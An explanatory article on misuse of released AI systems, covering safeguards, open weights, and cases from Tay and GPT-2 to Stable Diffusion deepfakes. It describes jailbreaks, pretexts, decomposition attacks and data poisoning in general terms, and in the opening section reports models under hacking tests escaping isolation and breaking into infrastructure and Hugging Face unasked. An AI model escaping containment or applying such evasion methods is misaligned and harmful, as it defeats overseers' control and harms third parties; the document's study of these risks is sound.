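# Misuse of released AI systems, and whether developers can foresee it

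## What misuse is and what a developer can do about it

Misuse of an AI system is a person's deliberate use of it to cause harm or break its rules. Most of the systems concerned are general-purpose, such as chatbots and image generators. They learn from very large collections of text or pictures and then respond to a prompt, which is whatever the user types or uploads. One such system can draft a letter, explain a disease and write software, and its developer does not know in advance which of these a given user will want, or why. Misuse becomes a serious problem at release, when the developer makes the system available outside the company, whether to selected users, to all users, or as a file that anyone can download. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse, and they range from choosing the training data to closing some users' accounts.

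### Misuse, misbehaviour and accidents

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a network of fake dating apps that were designed to defraud their users and whose operators used Claude. This is a plain case of misuse because the operators intended the harm and used the AI system as a tool.

A system can also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

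Accidents can happen without a malicious user or a system that oversteps its bounds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with kidney disease and a history of falls. Even a doctor needs time to check the answer. If it is wrong and the doctor follows it, the patient may bleed even though no one intended harm.

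Which safeguard can help depends on the cause of the harm. Isolating a model during tests can help keep it from breaking out of its test environment, but stopping a fraudster with an account takes a different measure, such as a ban. Intention separates misuse from accidents, and it is not always visible from outside. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on downloadable AI models, cites findings that well-meaning users can get past a model's guardrails by accident, often without current evaluations detecting it. A person with worse aims could use the same gap deliberately, which would be misuse.

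### How people misuse a system by prompting it

Some misuse doesn't require tricking the system. *AI governance challenges part 2*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that abilities as generic as reading and writing text are harmless or dangerous depending on what people do with them. A swindler can ask for a warm, fluent message to a stranger and get it, because honest people ask for the same thing. The request triggers no safeguard, and the harm happens later and somewhere else.

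If the system would refuse a plain request, the user may add a false pretext, claiming a profession or purpose that would make the request legitimate if it were true. The system usually cannot check the claim. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) judges existing safety methods by whether they take account of a request's real-world context and whether that context comes from a source that an adversary would find hard to manipulate. A pretext typed by the user does not meet the second criterion, because the user controls what it says.

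Another approach is to split a harmful job into parts that each look like an ordinary technical question, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a car thief who asks two questions about the ignition in separate conversations, neither of which reveals the theft. A safeguard that examines requests one at a time can't detect this kind of attack.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system so that it does what its safeguards should block. The request may be openly harmful, but the wording around it keeps the system from refusing. Jailbreaks consist of ordinary text, so finding one can take little technical knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and whoever finds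 it can reuse it or pass it on. Systems have become more resistant, but in the tests behind the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The newest form of misuse involves agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user supplies a goal and the agent works out the steps. Anthropic describes the change in the hacking operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 as one "from assistant to orchestrator". It sees the larger danger in attackers who can work faster, more deeply and against more targets with fewer resources. Much public discussion is instead about AI that writes new attack code in bulk. The company chose these operations as its most notable and novel cases,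 so they are poor evidence of ordinary misuse, but they do show that people hand over whole stages of an attack.

### Why the text of a request often cannot settle the matter

A capability is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Nearly all capabilities in computer security are dual use. OpenAI notes that the abilities that help a defender find and fix weak points in software also help an intruder exploit them. The same difficulty arises in biology. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's systems stopped a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to change how well it spreads and evades immunity. Scientists write grant applications, and some laboratories study such changes openly. Anthropic filed the case under biological misuse. The Nuclear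 Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary on the same report, more cautiously describes researchers whose work had "potential dual-use implications". The application alone does not show which description fits the person who sent it.

If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send the same words, even the cleverest filter that reads only those words must either serve both or refuse both. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. If, hypothetically, one sender in 10,000 has bad intentions, a rule that blocks the request produces 9,999 false positives for each misuser it stops. That may be acceptable when the harm could be a pandemic and absurd when it is a rude email. Telling the two senders apart would require independent evidence of who they are and what they are doing. *Access Controls Will Solve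 the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes to get this evidence by verifying users, but leaves open which checks to use and for which kinds of risk.

### Safeguards in the order in which they act

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI survey by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, describes five practices that leading developers currently use against the gravest misuse by non-state actors, namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Data filtering and later training change the model itself, while monitoring and access control apply to the service through which people use it. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, does not block misuse on its own, but developers use its results to set the terms of release and design the other four. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar scheme in its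 *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

Developers can first act against misuse before training starts, by removing harmful material from the training data. A model trained without virology papers is less able to help with a virus, and an image generator trained without nudity is harder to use for making fake sexual pictures. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better against a broad field of knowledge than against a narrow behaviour. Filtering such large datasets is also expensive, and the filters make mistakes, partly because whether a document is harmful depends on its context.

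Later in training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Human raters score its answers, and the training favours the ones they prefer. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks such as jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly. These methods teach the model to withhold dangerous knowledge but don't remove it. Developers also need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so they tend to lag behind attackers. The Frontier Model Forum also lists unlearning, which tries to suppress a dangerous ability the model has already acquired.

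The next step is testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists attack the system as a misuser would) and human uplift trials. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the system than with the other tools available. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An uplift trial compares the results of a group that has access to a model with those of a similar group that does not. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. This is a large gain in knowledge, which is only part of what an attack requires.

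*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study that came closer to the real task. In it, 527 people without specialist training wrote attack plans in all four CBRN domains, and 67 experts judged the plans against thresholds set before data collection. The developer then updated its content moderation and trained the model against the weaknesses the study had found. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that testing can lead to repairs before release, though repeating the same tests reveals little about weaknesses the first round missed.

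At release, the developer decides who can use the system and on what terms. Access gating restricts access to a system, or its riskier functions, based on vetting, identity, payment or purpose. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "Know Your Customer" checks, scaled to the risk. In a staged release, the developer starts with weaker versions or smaller groups of users and watches what happens before going further. Usage terms in a contract, policy or licence set out what users may not do. They don't directly prevent misuse, but they give the developer grounds to act against it. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as risky. The developer must weigh their strictness against false positives.

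Once people are using the system, the developer can watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the product. OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Monitoring can catch a harmful task split across several requests, which a check on single requests misses, but only if someone keeps the records. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a system for these customers, which looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. A banned user can still switch to another company's system, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group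 FAR.AI, found that some companies' defences are hardened while others can be broken quickly and cheaply.

Since every safeguard misses some attacks, developers use several together, a strategy called defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and miss them independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. That independence is doubtful, though, because a disguise that gets an attack past the model may well get it past the classifier too.

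### What survives the release of open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Many of the safeguards above depend on users reaching the model through its developer, and people who download the weights no longer have to.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Effect once the weights are public |
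|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Holds up best; a misuser must train the missing knowledge back in |
| Training to refuse | During training | Comes with the download, but users can train it away |
| Unlearning | During training | Doubtful; retraining may revive the ability |
| Evaluation | Before release | Still informs the decision, if testers also try altered versions |
| Access gating | At release | Ends with the public download |
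| Usage terms | At release | Continue as a licence, with little means of spotting a breach |
| Classifiers | At release | Work only where whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Monitoring and bans | After release | Do not reach private copies |
| Withdrawal | After release | Hosting sites can remove the file; existing copies remain |

Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data prevented later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though this may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for its gpt-oss models of August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Other research has shown that people can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples.

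Defenders of open release often argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues accept this measure but warn that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer who misjudges the risk can only apply the lesson to later models, while the filters on a hosted model can be tightened the same day.

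### Three questions about foresight

Saying that a developer "anticipated misuse" can mean that it foresaw the kind of misuse, such as fraud or fake sexual images, the method people would use to get the system to help, or the scale, including how many people would do it, how fast, and with how much damage. A company may ban fraud in its usage terms on the first day and still not foresee that scammers will use fake dating apps, or how many victims there will be.

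Different safeguards require a developer to foresee different things about misuse. Knowing what kind of misuse to expect is enough to write a usage policy or filter a dataset, but adversarial training needs examples of the method. The expected scale of misuse affects how much monitoring a company needs and whether it should release the system at all.

The kinds of misuse are the easiest to list. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. Specific methods are harder to foresee, because a general-purpose system operates in what Bengio and colleagues call an open-ended domain, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. Developers may also foresee a kind of misuse but remain unsure how much their models would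 contribute to it. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Scale is the least tested of the three. The harm from one kind of misuse is roughly the number of people who try it, times the share who get past the safeguards, times the damage from each success. Red-teaming gives some idea of the share who get past the safeguards, and uplift trials give some idea of the damage, but no laboratory test measures how many people will try. A staged release comes closest, because the developer can count attempts among a small group of users before opening the system to everyone, although early users may be the least likely to misuse it.

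## Two early cases: Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019

In March 2016 Microsoft opened a chatbot called Tay to everyone on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Three years later OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, and took nine months to release it in full because it feared misuse. OpenAI found hardly any misuse. Both companies had thought about misuse in advance, but Microsoft underestimated it and OpenAI overestimated it.

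### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on a Wednesday, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016), and by Friday the company had apologised. The bot imitated the conversation of a 19-year-old woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, it kept learning after launch by using people's replies to refine its conversational model. This made Tay useful for research, but it also let anyone with a Twitter account influence what the bot wrote next.

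Some users sent Tay deliberately offensive phrases. Within hours, the account was parroting such material, and it eventually produced inflammatory posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Parroting requires no learning, since the user supplies the words. The posts Tay composed itself were more worrying because they suggested that the users' material had entered the data from which the bot built its replies. Researchers call this data poisoning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) treats Tay as the standard example of harm done by people with little skill and few resources.

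Microsoft began deleting Tay's posts. Several of the bot's replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video-game world, were almost identical. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, a Washington Post reporter suspected that staff had started editing the output that day, while Gizmodo wrote that the bot seemed hard-wired to reject the campaign. If Microsoft did set those answers in advance, it had foreseen at least one subject on which people would try to provoke the bot. The company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 posts. Tay averaged about 100 posts a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out, so automatic filters had to do nearly all the screening.

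Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He said that the company had built in a variety of filters and stress-tested the bot with a small set of users, but had not prepared for a coordinated attack through a specific vulnerability. Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, so it is hard to judge whether a competent tester would have found it. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when the company could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and it posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

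Microsoft had some evidence that Tay would be safe, because it had launched a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* describes millions of young people exchanging messages with XiaoIce, often when they had a broken heart or had lost a job. Lee cited XiaoIce in the apology. Motherboard found this unconvincing because XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse Twitter was already known for. XiaoIce had a great many users, but few of them seem to have wanted to sabotage it. On Twitter, successful provocations were also public, which gave people an audience and a reason to try again.

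Microsoft therefore partly foresaw the kind of misuse, since it would not have installed filters on the chatbot without expecting some offensive output. By its own account, it did not foresee the method. It also did not foresee the scale, which its testing could hardly have revealed, because a small group of invited users does not behave like a crowd of strangers competing to get the worst reply.

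### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI's researchers knew the Tay case and noted that the public could not poison GPT-2 as they had poisoned Tay, because GPT-2 had finished its training before release. The researchers also noted that users could still give it malicious prompts, or set the tone of its output with a long opening passage.

GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening line, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported reasonable results about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and worse ones on technical subjects. Some samples described fires burning under water. Even so, the model was much better than earlier systems. OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation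 of other people online, automated abusive or fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It added that there might be others it could not yet anticipate.

So OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights, and the larger ones generally produced more coherent text. In May 2019 OpenAI named this approach "staged release", a term still in use.

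| Month in 2019 | Size of model released | What OpenAI published or began alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, a simple detector, and an offer of research partnerships |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects and a template contract for sharing models |
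| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

(The first announcements gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models, beginning with 117 million.)

Delaying release was nearly the only safeguard, because OpenAI could not monitor or recall any version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. In the licence, OpenAI asked users to behave responsibly and to label text that GPT-2 had generated. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce the licence, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

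### What OpenAI learned in the intervals

OpenAI used the nine months to study whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing, whether readers believed it, and whether extremists could use it. It gave four outside groups access to the unreleased models under contract. Cornell University studied credibility, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied extremist use. The University of Texas at Austin studied detection of the model's writing after retraining, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

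Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's first detector relied on the frequency of words and word pairs. In a test where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, the figures rose to 97% and 93%, because the text was more predictable, but someone misusing the model would have no reason to restrict it this way. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without changing the detector, accuracy fell to 76%.

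By November OpenAI had adapted another language model into a detector that caught about 95% of text from the largest GPT-2. Its earlier *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had put the requirement for a working system at an estimated 99.9% to 99.99%. The gap matters because people wrote most online text at the time. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 posts a day on a site that receives a million genuine ones. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and metadata, such as how fast an account posts and which other accounts share its internet address. It published the detector anyway, while admitting that this would help people evade it.

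Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. They first used stories that a person had selected from the model's output, as an editor in a propaganda office might. In one group, 72% judged these stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In their second study, software cleaned up the stories with no human selection, and 200 people per model each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away. Others were less forgiving, and one complained about a story in which the United States and North Korea had already fought two long nuclear wars. None said they thought a machine had written the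 text.

All the stories in the second study continued the same opening sentence, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the scores are weak evidence about other subjects. OpenAI nevertheless said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to publish the largest model. That reasoning is sound but limited, because it compares the largest model only with the one released before it. The larger increase in the survey, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a model that OpenAI had already made public in August.

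The Middlebury team collected writings from four ideologies (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism), retrained a copy of GPT-2 on each, and generated about 50 passages per copy. Each copy soon took on the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that sorted the passages by topic separated them largely along ideological lines. The copies sometimes strayed from their ideologies, as when the white supremacist one called for the destruction of Christianity. An existing detector, Grover, missed most of the output. But because it almost never flagged human writing, the researchers thought an analyst would have grounds for suspicion if even one or two per cent of an account's posts set off such a detector. The study established that a group with some technical skill could produce propaganda this way, but it could not show that any group wanted to.

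To look for signs of misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with few skills, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. In the lower two tiers it found talk about misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no working code and only a few explicit plans. They also admitted that this method could not detect the top tier, which they considered most likely to have both the means and the motive.

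In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. It had no record of what people did with downloaded copies, so the finding covers only misuse that was visible in the places where it looked. That is still informative about amateurs, who tend to boast about what they have done, but it is weak evidence about governments. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

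### How far other groups undid the delay

A staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and several of them also chose to hold back their larger models. In late May, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had introduced Grover, a model that could both generate and detect fake news. They published the training code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to researchers who requested it by email. Shevlane found that they vetted applicants by searching for their names on Google. The two institutions published the largest model in September.

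In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a plan to release it. Leahy had never worked with this type of model before and spent around 200 hours on the copy. Google supplied the computing, worth about $43,000, for free. OpenAI's head of policy telephoned to explain the risks of disinformation, but did not quite persuade Leahy. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the control of very advanced AI, then conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that developers should get into the habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. This argument changed Leahy's mind at once. The copy later proved much weaker than the original.

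On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did so. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Gokaslan said Google had a commercial motive, because its chips were then the easiest to train such models on and GPT-2 was good marketing for them. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, with controls that let the user choose the style and subject of the text. Critics had argued that GPT-2 would be of little use to propagandists partly because it lacked such controls.

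Shevlane concludes that the policy delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by four to seven months. That is less than the nine months OpenAI took, but more than critics had predicted; one professor had said that one person could reproduce the results in a month or two. Several months is enough time for some useful research, and *Release Strategies* would have had much less to report if OpenAI had published everything in February. By November, though, OpenAI was holding back something others already offered. It acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its timetable to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

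### The dispute over the decision

Many researchers disliked the policy from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with colleagues saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. The company had also let a few media outlets try GPT-2 before most scientists could, which made the reaction worse. One researcher remarked "So it's dangerous now" after noting that the model had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

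The difficulty behind the joke is real. Progress in the field comes in small steps, and a developer who wants to justify caution has to say which step calls for it. That means claiming that its own work is new and powerful, as a developer seeking investment or scientific credit would also do. Shevlane argues that outsiders could not tell the two motives apart. The interviews do support the view that OpenAI's concern was sincere. Staff described being alarmed by the samples while the model was still in training, and people had urged them not to release it before the American elections of November 2018.

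The objection about open science was more practical. Scientists normally test a model by sharing it, and four partner groups were a poor substitute for a whole field. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, said that OpenAI had offered only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version, which was no use for research on defences, so the Grover team built its own model. The Brown students also built theirs because they could not get access. The restriction was thus part of the reason others made copies, which then undermined it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their place over an unflattering result.

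Zellers's argument for access assumes that studying models helps protect against their misuse. Sometimes it does. Grover, for example, was a decent detector. But Shevlane points out that such detectors only help if websites pay to run them and the public cares about the results.

The best defence of OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model applied even if the model was not dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how their releases might be misused. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure whether the decision was right. A senior member of staff told Shevlane that the field would need different publication habits within about five years, and could not form them overnight. On this view, 2019 was a good time to practise because a mistake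 would do little harm.

There is some evidence that the practice took hold. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, held back its larger models until OpenAI released its own. The Israeli company AI21 did the same. It thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but deferred to colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights, and in early 2020 Google and Microsoft also withheld the weights of large language models. OpenAI staff attributed some of this to fear of bad press rather than concern about misuse. Staged release now usually means giving a finished system to fewer people first, as with Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026.

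### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. This time it kept the weights and ran the model as a service, at first by invitation only, so it could see what customers did. About seven months earlier, in its final GPT-2 report, OpenAI had predicted that someone would eventually offer a public service for producing text at scale, though it could not say when. It warned that such a service would put misuse within reach of unskilled people.

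OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had designed its rules and monitoring around the risks identified in research, above all influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI said that it had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy.

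Medical spam was a common use but a foreseen one, since the February 2019 list included spam. The racist role-play is more likely to have been a real surprise. The list did include abusive posts on social media, but those have a target and an audience. A person who acts out a fantasy with a chatbot may have neither, so an analyst who starts by asking who could be attacked will probably not think of this use.

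OpenAI also misjudged how people would misuse its model. It knew of earlier influence operations in which people had written long misleading articles by hand, so it limited the length of GPT-3's answers. A trial with longer texts then showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can amplify misleading material that already exists.

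The 2022 account is a limited test of the original forecast because it doesn't break down the hundreds of cases and counts only those OpenAI caught. A spammer who sends the same kind of advertisement all day is easier to notice than a competent propagandist who asks for a few ordinary paragraphs of political opinion. Propagandists could also have run GPT-2 or one of its copies instead, with no one watching. Still, the comparison is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's early safeguards were aimed at too narrow a set of people. Critics have disputed OpenAI's broader conclusion about how much developers learn from real use.

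Disinformation did appear later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts involved in influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister, along with accounts used by romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials. These cases include fake political content and impersonation, two of the misuses feared in 2019, so the GPT-2 announcement predicted the kinds of misuse well.

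OpenAI was much worse at predicting the scale and timing of misuse. In 2019 GPT-2 was too unreliable to save a propagandist much work, and OpenAI conceded in its final report that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than it had thought. Large automated campaigns required better models and an easy-to-use service. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes one such campaign, AkiraBot, which used a much later OpenAI model to write a unique message for each website and so evade filters that look for repeated text. OpenAI had named automated spam as a danger when it first announced GPT-2, and by the time of AkiraBot it could monitor its customers. The campaign still ran for four months before an outside security firm reported it and OpenAI closed the account.

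## Stable Diffusion and later open-weight models: sexual images made without consent

OpenAI could close the AkiraBot account because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. It had the same power over users of DALL-E 2, an image generator it ran as a service. The start-up Stability AI gave up that power over a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Both generators came out in 2022, within five months of each other. People soon used Stable Diffusion, and models built from it, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The targets were mostly celebrities at first, and later included people the users knew. In 2025 people began using open-weight video generators to make sexual videos without consent too. By then developers had a precedent for this kind of misuse, which OpenAI had lacked with GPT-2.

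### DALL-E 2: filters, a waiting list and suspensions

OpenAI's first safeguard was to filter the training data. It built classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures among hundreds of millions of captioned images, and set them to discard anything doubtful. OpenAI reasoned that it could always train a model on more material later, whereas removing something it had already learned would be much harder. To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it. The filter removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. It also made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions but "man" only 6% rarer, and almost all the chief executives in the filtered model's images were men. OpenAI reduced this skew by giving some of the remaining images extra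 weight in training.

The other safeguards were part of the service. From April 2022, OpenAI admitted people gradually and asked for their email addresses and reasons for wanting access. It blocked prompts that contained explicit terms or famous names, checked the generated images, and suspended users who kept trying to make prohibited ones. It also asked early users not to share realistic faces. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images by mid-May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations, or at most about 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. However, the early users were hand-picked, and the figure excludes violations that OpenAI missed.

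Outsiders had little success either. MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in a 2022 essay that they knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images from DALL-E 2, though people on Reddit described trying and losing their accounts. Other researchers later got some sexual content past the filters, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

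OpenAI's report on DALL-E 2's risks barely mentioned that others might build a similar model with fewer safeguards, although others had already copied GPT-3. Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible for what followed because of this omission, and because it had proved that such a model was possible and published much of the method. This is only partly fair, since researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion and built on their own earlier research, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

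### Why Stable Diffusion's safeguards did not hold

In August 2022, Stability AI offered the weights to researchers who applied and scheduled a public release for 22 August. A few days earlier, somebody leaked the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Mind Matters (2022) quotes a TechCrunch report of 24 August that people were already making nude pictures of celebrities. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate". The leak brought open access forward by only a few days, so it mattered far less than the decision to publish.

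The public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter and a licence, and drew on lessons from a beta test. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as removing outputs "that may not be desired by the model user", and adds that users can readily adjust it. The filter could help a user who asked for a beach scene and did not want nudity in it, but it did not protect the woman in the picture from a user who did, because it ran on the user's own computer, where the user could switch it off.

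The beta test had a similar gap. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testers had tried to make sexual images of real people. The licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use, but Stability AI, like OpenAI with GPT-2, could not see what people did with private copies.

The model behind these safeguards could already generate the images the filter was supposed to block. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a loosely curated collection from the web that contained pornography. In December 2023 a researcher showed that the collection also contained child sexual abuse material.

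Mostaque had a principled reason for publishing Stable Diffusion. Taipei Times (2022) quotes the view that control of such models should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". Stability AI must have expected sexual content, since it shipped a filter for it. The company seems to have planned much more for users who came across such content by accident than for users who wanted it.

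### From a published model to an abusive image

The first version of Stable Diffusion was not especially convenient for abuse, and early abusers mostly made images of celebrities. In September 2022 researchers released DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image model a new subject from three to five pictures. It has many innocent uses, but it also let abusers make sexual images of anyone they had a few ordinary photographs of.

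Kamachee and colleagues describe the supply chain that soon formed. A developer publishes a base model, and distribution sites, mainly Hugging Face and Civitai, host the file. Civitai is by far the most prominent site for models specialised in sexual content. Modifiers download the base model, retrain it for a particular purpose and upload the result, which others can modify again. App makers then put a simple web page in front of a modified model, so a customer needs only a photograph and a little money. Developers and distribution sites are the easiest places to intervene because they are few compared with modifiers, apps and users.

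Most modified models are small add-on files that work only with a base model. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight distribution sites and identified 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised something that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. About 95% were add-ons. The total counts copies and versions separately and includes many models that imitate copyrighted characters, so it is much larger than the number of tools for abusing real people. Only 935 models advertised the likeness of a real person. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, a summary of an earlier study of Hugging Face and Civitai, reports that 96% of the models for imitating real people targeted women.

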